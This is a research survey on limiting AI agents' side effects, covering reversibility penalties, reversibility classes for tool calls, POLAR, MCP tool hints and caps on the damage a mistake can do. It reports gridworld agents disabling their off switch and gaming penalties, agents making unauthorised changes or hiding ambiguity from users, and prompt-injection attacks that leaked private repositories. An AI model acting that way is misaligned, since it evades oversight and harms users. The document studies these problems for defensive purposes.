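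- If the robot pushes the box against the middle of a wall, it can no longer get behind the box to push it back. It can still slide the box along the wall into either corner, which leaves 3 × 8 = 24 states. The robot has lost 48 of 72, and d = 0.67.
- If the robot goes on to slide the box into a corner, the box can never move again. Only 8 states remain, so d = 64 ÷ 72 = 0.89.

Suppose the robot receives the penalty once, at the end, and would earn 1 extra point for cornering the box. Cornering it adds 0.22 × β to the penalty, so leaving the box at the wall is better if β is above about 4.5. A penalty that depended only on whether the robot could restore the starting state would be β in both cases, so it would give the robot no reason to leave the box at the wall.

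Krakovna and colleagues found the same in a slightly larger room, where a robot could reach its goal by a short route that pushed a box into a corner or a longer route that left the box movable. With the all-or-nothing penalty, called unreachability, the robot always took the short route. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

### The choice of baseline

The box stays where it is unless the robot pushes it, so the starting state is a natural baseline. In a world that changes by itself, the starting state can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state led the robot to take the sushi off the belt.

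Using what would have happened if the robot had never acted as the baseline removes this problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the robot earned its reward by rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot put it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalized only once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. The program also simulates what would happen if the robot did nothing more, to catch harm that comes later.

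| Penalty | Measured from the starting state | Measured from never acting | Measured from one step of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Corners the box | Corners the box; returns the vase to the belt in one of two versions | Corners the box |
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Returns the vase in most versions | Passes all three tests |
| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Returns the vase in one version and some of the time in the other | Passes all three tests |

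The table summarizes runs of 10,000 episodes, repeated 20 times per setting. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. An operator has no such score for choosing β, so the results show the penalties at their best.

Stepwise inaction also fails in some cases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent that is driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues add that if inaction on a winding road means a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Stepwise inaction also fails to reward desirable undoing. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside, but it is penalized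 for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, instead proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do later tasks, without giving it a reason to interfere. To solve the vase problem, the paper proposes rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

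The same choice comes up when somebody undoes an agent's work on ordinary files. In the experiments in *Can You Undo It?*, restoring a saved copy of a whole file returned it to the state the agent had found it in, but erased what another person had added since. That person lost their work, as the customer loses a meal in the sushi problem. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve.

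### Keeping other goals attainable

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could go on to score on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change in these scores compared with doing nothing:

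penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose that after doing nothing, a robot could still score 10 on arranging vases and 8 on keeping the floor clean. If it knocks over the only vase, these scores fall to 0 and 6. The penalty is the total drop, 10 + 2 = 12, divided by the original total of 18. Multiplied by λ, which is 0.67 in most of the experiments, this takes 0.45 off the reward. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the robot still gains by breaking the vase when there is no other way through. It gains more by going around the vase if the detour reduces the reward by less than 0.45.

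The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming more able to pursue the goals. This is useful when the agent has an off switch. An agent that is off can't score on anything, so disabling the switch raises nearly all the scores, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losses compared with never acting. Penalizing all changes prevented this but also discouraged useful changes.

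Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which included a box near a corner, a person in the robot's way, an off switch and a vase on a belt. The full version passed all five tests, relative reachability passed three and an ordinary learning agent passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used stepwise inaction and counted gains.

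The extra goals in all of these tests were random. As few as five were enough to prevent the side effect, because breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. If this held for real tools, an operator could judge how much an action limits later options without knowing exactly what the user wants. That would help the strong form of the claim, because error rate depends on what the user wants, which makes it hard to measure.

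The gridworlds are a weak basis for that hope. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the agents that passed every test had a perfect model of their world. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in much larger random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With only one random goal, the agent finished its tasks and avoided many but not all of the side effects.

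### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility without a reset policy or extra goals, by training a program to put pairs of observations in the order in which they happened. If recordings always show the vase whole before they show it in pieces, something irreversible probably happened in between. If the lamp is on before it is off in about half the recordings, switching it is probably reversible. The agent can use this estimate to avoid irreversible steps while it explores, or to reject them when it acts. The tests included Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable.

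The order of events is only indirect evidence of whether an action can be undone. If an agent has always opened a certain door and never closed it, opening the door looks irreversible in the recordings. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the ordering test for judging over a fixed span of time and using one threshold for every action. It replaces the test with a running estimate of how often the earlier state comes back within K steps, and adds a rollback. This is closer to how an operator would test an undo in software.

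*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned estimate of reversibility to decide when an agent should ask a person for help. Lindner and colleagues had already suggested that a high side-effect penalty could trigger a request for the designer's feedback instead of lowering the reward. Used this way, a measure of reversibility determines when the agent asks for approval, and its errors cause needless or missing requests.

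### What reachability leaves out

A reversible act can do great harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent will prefer releasing a small amount of poison to releasing a larger amount of oxygen, and changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not correct this.

The measure has the same weakness in the three-by-three room. If a valuable vase is added on a shelf, each of the room's 72 states comes in two forms, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Breaking the vase puts half of the 144 states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.50. The penalty for pushing the box against the wall is still 0.67, which is higher because the push makes more arrangements of the room unreachable.

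One reply is to give some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from people's feedback, and Turner and colleagues suggest extra goals that resemble the agent's real work. Lindner and colleagues object that the designer must then specify what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. They seem to be right. Reachability can show that an action closes off options, but somebody still has to estimate how severe the loss is.

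The result also depends on how the designer describes the states. If the description records only whether the box touches a wall, there are two states. Pushing the box to the wall makes one of them unreachable, and pushing it on into the corner removes no others, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.89 disappears. Too much detail also causes problems. In a world where small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather, every action leads to a different future from inaction. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty will then either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to prevent real damage. A coarser description helps unless the disturbances grow large enough to show in it.

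All of these measures are based on what the agent, rather than its user, can still reach. An agent that changes the password on its user's account can still get to every file and can change the password back, but the user can do neither. For permission rules, the relevant states are those the user or operator can restore without the agent's help.

In principle, a penalty handles useful acts that nobody can undo, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, better than a ban does, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In practice, whether the reward is large enough depends on the penalty's weight, β or λ. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing the episode meant giving up every other goal. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues note that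 a single step down can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly addresses how to set λ, the strength of the penalty. It extends attainable utility preservation to other kinds of score and adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a mathematical guarantee that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Although the method is built on reversibility, it still needs a count of those outcomes to set λ.

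### From gridworlds to tool calls

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that relative reachability in its exact form is impractical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every state with every other and needs a simulator to work out what inaction would have led to. Nobody could list every state of a company's email and files, for example. Work on learning without resets continues, for instance in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), but researchers studying language-model agents have mostly kept the questions from this earlier work and not its formulas. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, cites relative reachability as one of its precursors.

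*Can You Undo It?* describes POLAR, a 2026 system that is the most similar to the *Leave no Trace* rule. Before a tool call runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it, and blocks the call if its reversibility falls below a threshold. POLAR uses this search where *Leave no Trace* uses a learned reset policy. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) contrasts checks made while the agent runs with earlier work that mostly tested agents beforehand, for example by having a language model imitate the real tools so that risky actions had no consequences.

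*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It counts a side effect when the agent makes a change that the user did not authorise, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Eleven leading models did this in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so task success is a poor guide to what else the agent changed.

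When the request was ambiguous, 38.8% of runs had an unauthorised side effect, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. These rates differ by less than a factor of five, so severity could matter much more than frequency if losses differ by factors of thousands. However, the benchmark covers only office tasks that each contain a trap, and it does not estimate the size of the losses.

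Definitions based on changes can also miss irreversible acts that look harmless, such as reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on tasks where reading something can rule out a change the agent needs, and the agent can't undo this before the episode ends. A one-time download link that expires when someone opens it is similar. Most permission rules allow reads without a check, which is usually reasonable but can let irreversible ones through.

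### Where detection latency could enter

None of these measures has a term for how long a mistake goes unnoticed, though they include other delays. The discount in relative reachability depends on how many steps it takes to get back, and K in *Learning to Undo* limits that number. *Leave no Trace* treats the agent as stuck only after N failed resets, which is a kind of detection delay, but only for failures of the reset itself.

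An operator could treat Moldovan and Abbeel's recall time as the moment when somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong. A δ-safe policy would then be one whose mistakes can still be reversed with probability δ when they are discovered. Moldovan and Abbeel also mention a stricter version in which the agent must get back within a set time.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made the delay explicit. In their model, the agent works from an uncertain idea of its goal until step t, when a person reveals the true one. Apart from a scaling constant on the first part, the agent should maximise the average of

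Σ γⁱ × r(sᵢ) for steps 0 to t, plus γᵗ⁺¹ × options(sₜ)

Here γ is the discount factor, r is the agent's estimate of the reward, and options(sₜ) measures how well the agent could still pursue the various possible goals from sₜ, its state when the correction arrives at step t. The first part includes the harm done before the correction. The second part depends on what is still possible at step t, so an undo that expired at step t − 1 adds nothing to it.

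With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on keeping options open is 0.90 if the correction comes after 10 steps, 0.36 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. As the delay grows without limit, the agent can do no better than follow its best guess. Being able to undo a mistake therefore helps little if the mistake stays hidden for a long time, and getting the action right the first time matters more. This effect depends on discounting, since without it only the options that remain at the time of the correction count, however late that is.

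The stepwise penalty of Krakovna and colleagues can be adapted similarly. To catch delayed harm, it compares the future after an action with the future after inaction at each later step k, and gives step k the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. This weight is also the probability that someone first finds the mistake at step k, if the chance of finding it is 1 − γ at every step. Suppose an agent deletes a file, the file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, and each step is a day. If the reachability measure itself is undiscounted, the penalty is γ³⁰ times that for a permanent deletion. If discovery takes 9 days on average, γ is 0.9 and the penalty is 4% of that for a permanent deletion. If it takes 99 days, γ is 0.99 and the penalty is 74%. An operator who set γ from the average time to discovery would get the undo-window formula, in whole days instead of continuous time.

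Both adaptations still assume that the delay does not depend on what the agent did. An agent that takes down a website will be alerted within minutes, but if it changes a digit in a customer's address, nobody may complain until a parcel goes missing. Each mistake might take a minute to repair, and a measure of reachability could give them the same score. The operator therefore has to determine detection latency separately for each kind of action.

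## Sorting tool calls by whether they can be undone

There is no practical formula for reachability, so an operator who wants to base permission rules on reversibility has to judge each tool's reversibility separately. In November 2026, *Can You Undo It?* set out a procedure for this, called Reversibility Classes. The procedure assigns each tool call one of five classes before the call runs, and the harness uses the class to decide whether the call needs approval.

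### Three conditions and five classes

Under the scheme, an action is exactly restorable only if three conditions hold:

- a full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy from before the action;
- whoever acted can write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. It may show a customer's old phone number after an agent has overwritten it, without giving the agent permission to restore it. The agent that removed another customer from a waiting list failed the second condition.

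The information needed to undo an action usually has to be saved beforehand, since the action can destroy it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working on the same data, therefore builds its tools in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the structure and all the rows. Tools that email outsiders or make payments have no third part, because no preparation could make those actions reversible.

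Many actions cannot be undone exactly, so Reversibility Classes defines four more classes. The examples below are real tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | What it covers | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Showing the edits selected for the next Git commit | Run |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Committing those edits | Run, then notify |
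| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or run within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access and credentials also belong here | Clearing the selection of edits for the next commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or destruction beyond recovery | Running any query that writes to a database | Never run on the agent's own authority |

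The released software uses simpler rules than those in the last column. It holds every R2, R3 and R4 call for approval and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the harness's existing rules.

The operator classifies a tool by the effect that would be hardest to undo, assuming the call works as requested. A tool that accepts any write query could empty a table, so it is R4 even if the agent mostly uses it to correct spelling. The operator can then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. Each rule has to describe a narrow form that is known to be harmless, because a rule that only checks for dangerous words could miss harmful calls. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that writes. Any call that nobody has classified gets R4.

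Operators can also adjust a class for their own installation if they record the reason, but they cannot lower the class of a disclosure. For example, if the harness copies a private file before every edit and confirms that the copy exists, editing that file becomes R1. If the copy fails, the call returns to its stricter class.

### Whether people would assign the same class

The scheme comes with a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. Each server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The registry's labels are drafts written with AI assistance. One of the paper's two authors then reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a class for 148.

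| Class in the registry | Tools | Review gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are R4. The share of irreversible calls may differ, because each tool is labeled by the worst it can do, and agents use some tools far more than others.

The review gave 75 of the 148 tools the same class as the registry, 67 a higher class and six a lower one. The review and the registry agreed on 85% of tools at the two ends of the scale but only 21% of those in the middle three classes. The R1 row matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent can change something without asking. The reviewer moved 30 of the 31 tools in that row to a class that needs approval. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the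 change and who could carry out the recovery.

This was a weak test of agreement because the reviewer approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Even so, it suggests that operators can't always judge reversibility from a tool's description. They can tell a harmless read from a sent email, but whether a change can be safely undone seems to depend on facts that the description leaves out.

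The software applied the declared rules correctly in all 738 checks. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the result shows that the program works as designed but doesn't establish whether the rules are right.

### The labels that tools already carry

Many tools come with labels from their suppliers. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) describes four optional hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something or only add to it, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. If a hint is missing, the standard defaults to the riskier answer. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the July revision of the standard.

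*Can You Undo It?* also translated the hints into its own classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, those that reach external systems became R4, other destructive tools became R3, and the remainder became R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers compensation. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, and was stricter for 85 of those. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask permission. Under the hints, it would have to ask before using 41 more tools and would no longer have to ask for 20, including ten that the registry rates R4 and the suppliers mark as read-only. Since the registry's labels are drafts, these figures measure disagreement rather than error.

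A bigger problem is that many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started servers drawn at random from the official registry and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. On each server that offered tools, either all of them had hints or none did. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that only 26% had no hints, but one publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools counted and labelled every one. Without that publisher's tools, 47% had no hints.

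The programs that run agents also mostly ignore the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source programs, and in 39 of them marking a tool as destructive did not change how a call proceeded. The paper also estimated the effect of following the standard's cautious defaults and asking the user before every call that the hints did not mark as safe. Across pairings of 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools, the share in which the call runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. For tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairings in which the user has to approve would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Giving unknown tools the strictest class would therefore stop most destructive calls from running without approval, but users would have to approve many more harmless calls until somebody classified those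 tools.

The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools that their suppliers label as safe. A hint is only the supplier's claim, and the Model Context Protocol's guidance is for developers to rely on sandboxing or network controls wherever they need a guarantee.

### Replaying recorded runs

*Can You Undo It?* tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the study could link it to a particular tool call in 29 of the 47.

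The replay led to a rule that applies to the whole session. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, since the address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

| Rule | Attack actions held for approval, of 29 | Approvals needed in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
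| Hold high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold everything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session rule | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The classes caught all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the crude rule about writes, but the extra 11 depend entirely on how the study treated web pages. All 11 came from simulated tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program. Without the assumption about web pages, the classes held as many attack actions as the crude rule and saved four approvals out of 1,895. In these runs, sorting writes by how far they could be undone brought almost no benefit. It might bring more for an agent that mainly edits local files, where a saved copy can move many calls into R1.

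When the study assumed that a copy was saved before each change to a private file, 15 calls no longer needed approval, and 14 of them were in runs with planted instructions. The simulated restoration worked every time, so the files were safe, but the operator would have lost 14 chances to notice that something was wrong.

*Can You Undo It?* acknowledges that its replay kept counting calls after the point where a refusal would have changed the run, and that it did not measure financial loss, delay or user behaviour. It also acknowledges that the study does not establish that the registry is accurate overall or that independent reviewers would agree on the classes.

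### Searching for the undo before acting

A class records somebody's judgement that an undo exists. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had a program look for the undo itself before each call that would change something. It works in five steps:

1. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed, for example which other tool undoes it and what that undo loses. Each entry has a weight, w, for how confident the person is.
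2. Before a call, the program rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made.
3. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for an undo for each one.
4. It scores every undo and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores.
5. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

An exact inverse scores w. A conditional undo scores w if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a fraction the person sets for that type of cost. Anything that uses up an irreplaceable item or has an effect outside the system scores 0.

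Suppose an agent proposes to change a flight. The entry has a weight of 0.95, and changing the flight back loses 10% in fees, so the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the fees were 20%, the score would be 0.76 and the program would block the call. If the agent also proposed to email a certificate to the customer, the score would drop to 0. Rebooking a cancelled flight counts as compensation even when the price is the same, because the airline issues a new reservation number.

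Taking the lowest score gives ten changes that each lose 10% the same score as one such change, although the total loss is ten times as large. A cheap ticket and an expensive one also score the same. The score measures only reversibility, so an operator would have to limit the blast radius separately.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six models and 150 runs for each combination of model and business. With POLAR, the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 with the two stronger ones. For the shop, it fell with five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. POLAR often blocked the shop's returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, although a customer may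 legitimately ask for either.

In a further test, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses as undos for the airline tools. None of those tools has an exact inverse, so the program blocked nearly every change. This was the weakest version of the search, yet it raised the score of the one model tested by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gain may therefore have come from stopping an unreliable agent, with or without a search for an undo.

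This is relevant to the strong form of the claim. POLAR doesn't account for how often an agent is wrong, and it tended to lower task scores more for models that scored higher without it, which would be expected if it blocked more correct calls. This pattern is based on only six models per domain. Task scores also don't measure the harm that blocked calls would have done, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

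POLAR never executes the undo it finds. If the person who wrote the entries forgot that a tool also sends an email, the program may approve the call.

### Right for the tool, wrong for the deployment

The recovery experiments in *Can You Undo It?* suggest that whether a tool call can be undone depends on the situation as well as the tool. They covered six Git and SQLite tools in 16 situations, each with two sets of data, and the same undo worked in one situation and failed in another. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore seems too simple in treating a task's reversibility as a property of its tools that is known before work begins.

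For an ordinary Git commit, the documented undo command restored everything the study measured, which fits the R1 label. During an unfinished merge of two branches, the same command erased Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Creating a database table is R2 because dropping the table can leave a small internal table behind. If somebody had since added a row, dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery.

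Restoring a saved copy of a whole file can likewise erase later edits, so the study also tried a more cautious rule that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This kept a colleague's work but left the agent's edit for a person to sort out.

Labels can also be too strict. The tool for write queries is labelled R4, and a command to roll back its change failed because the change was already final. But if the harness had saved the old values, a second query could restore them. In the study, that query changed a row only if it still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite later changes.

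Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the page. In the study, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three browsers, while text on a page that saved every keystroke locally was recovered in all three. The registry has only one label for closing a tab, R3.

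All these classes also assume that the call worked. If the connection drops during a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a refund is then risky, because it may pay out money that never came in. An operator can avoid this risk if the payment service lets the agent look up the outcome first.

### Disclosure

Reversibility Classes puts any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because deleting it does not make its readers forget it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that successfully withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. Nothing in the company's software can reverse the supplier's action. The company can protect itself only by controlling who sees the offer and when.

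The boundary is less clear when a notice is only a by-product. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may email the new time to guests from other firms. The scheme classifies this change by whether somebody can restore the calendar entry, but a reviewer who takes the emails into account would choose R4. *Can You Undo It?* acknowledges that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

R4 also covers very different losses. A routine delivery notice to a customer and a trade secret sent to a competitor are equally impossible to recall. An operator would be reckless to allow both, but forbidding both would leave the agent unable to answer email.

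A leak of private data can start with a tool that changes nothing. Model Context Protocol notes that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The danger arises when the same session gives an agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages out, because a stranger's text may contain instructions that the model follows. The four hints describe each tool separately, so they cannot show that a combination of tools is dangerous. A group set up by Model Context Protocol is discussing whether hints should be able to change between calls.

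### When the agent sees the label

Labelling an action as reversible can change how an agent behaves. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that matched two records, such as a request to cancel a reservation under a name that two customers shared. The search showed one record but reported that there were two. In one experiment with 13 models, they described the action as reversible and supplied a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 models that acted, 11 told the user about the ambiguity in no more than half of the runs in which they acted.

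The undo made each mistake less harmful, but it also made mistakes more likely, and the user often had no warning that anything needed undoing. An operator who adds an undo should therefore measure the error rate again and have the harness notify the user instead of leaving that to the agent.

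## Limiting how far one mistake can reach

The harness notifies the user after the agent has acted, and the amount of repair work depends on what the agent could access. An operator can limit much of that access beforehand, starting with a list of what is allowed.

### Listing the blast radius

The list should cover what the agent's credentials open, what those systems set off in turn, and who outside the organisation sees the result.

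It is safer to judge how far an agent's mistake could reach from its credentials than from the job it is supposed to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store projects in repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. Such excess is common. The paper cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

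Next, the operator traces what each system can trigger or give access to. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the policy on who may delete backups, or find a stored password. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt misses all of these routes. In the PocketOS deletion, one token gave access to both the live database and its backups. Ordinary automation can also extend an agent's reach. If every change to a firm's main code updates its website automatically, an agent allowed to edit one file in that code can change what every visitor sees.

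The list should include outsiders even if the agent can only read, because what it reads may end up in something it writes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories into public view.

Several agents can reach further together than their individual permissions suggest. Suppose one agent may read customer records and save notes in a shared folder, and another may email anything in that folder to suppliers. Neither could leak the records alone, but together they could. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a way to screen for such combinations. A match means only that somebody should review the permissions, not that a leak has occurred.

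Finally, the operator should test the list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends attempting a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary login to confirm that the system refuses it. A login with extra rights should be able to make the intended change but not neighbouring destructive ones. Any later change to a role or tool can make the results outdated.

### One action, a fast run and many copies

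A single refund of $200 can lose $200. An agent that pays refunds all day can lose far more before anyone intervenes:

greatest loss before containment = loss per action × actions per hour × hours until somebody stops it

If an agent can issue up to 30 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and somebody notices and stops it after 6 hours, the most it can lose is 200 × 30 × 6 = $36,000. This bound assumes that every refund is wrong. If one refund in a hundred were wrong at random, the expected loss would be at most $360. But an agent that has misread the refund policy may make the same mistake with every customer, and then the loss can come close to $36,000.

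A daily cap of $2,000 limits the loss to $2,000 if someone detects the mistake within a day. At full speed, the agent would reach the cap after ten refunds, or 20 minutes, and have to stop even if nobody had noticed the mistake. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because if the count restarts at midnight, the agent can lose $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

Running fifty copies of the agent multiplies the bound by 50, and so does setting fifty separate caps. The table assumes the agents work around the clock.

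| Arrangement | Stopped after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no cap | $6,000 | $36,000 | $432,000 |
| One agent, $2,000 cap | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 50 agents, no cap | $300,000 | $1.8 million | $21.6 million |
| 50 agents, $2,000 cap each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 50 agents, one shared $20,000 cap | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Whether fifty agents fail together depends on why they fail. Suppose each has a 1% chance per day of losing its full $2,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a day whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, more than three agents fail on only about one day in 600. If all fifty run the same model and misread the same unclear policy, they fail together on one day in 100 and lose $100,000 in total.

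*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that each stay within their own cap but together overspend when they react to the same price spike. It proposes a single running balance, kept by software that the agents cannot alter. For each action, the software deducts the loss it expects to remain after any recovery, and it refuses or escalates actions that would overdraw the balance. According to the paper, losses can still exceed the recorded amount if a common trigger causes losses that the deductions treated as independent. A shared balance also lets one faulty agent use up the allowance of the other 49.

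Agents that start other agents need a similar rule. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for the damage it could contribute, and an agent may use a resource only if

score of the resource ≤ the agent's ceiling − what it has already used

A sub-agent starts from the amount its parent has already used and cannot raise the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.5 and the parent has used 0.3, the sub-agent could use a resource scored 0.2 but not one scored 0.3. The paper proves that no sub-agent in a chain can reach further than its parent. The proof covers one chain at a time, so ten sub-agents working in parallel would still need to share one running total.

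### What each limit costs

A cap has to leave room for ordinary business. An agent that pays 30 refunds an hour, typically $25 each, pays out $6,000 in an eight-hour day and would reach a $2,000 cap in under three hours. The operator would have to set the cap above $6,000, so a bad day could cost as much as a normal day's refunds. A limit on each refund may work better. If the agent needs a person's approval to pay more than $50, six hours of errors at the same rate cost at most $9,000, and staff handle only the larger claims.

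Narrow credentials can leave an agent without access it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends fitting permissions to the current task instead of granting a standing set. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this approach in an invented company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, a measure that counted the most dangerous permissions three times as much as the least dangerous. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed removed 84.4%.

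That second figure also counts permissions the model took away by mistake. Of the 100 test tasks, 21 lost at least one permission they needed. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, made the predictions, only 11 tasks lost one, but it also granted more unneeded permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should take needed permissions away from fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met this limit at any setting.

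Too little access can also cause errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a firm whose agents made decisions from partial information because their permissions were too narrow. It suggests giving agents broad read access and a separate login for each kind of change, with each login expiring after use. The separate logins reduce what an agent can damage, but broad read access increases what it can disclose.

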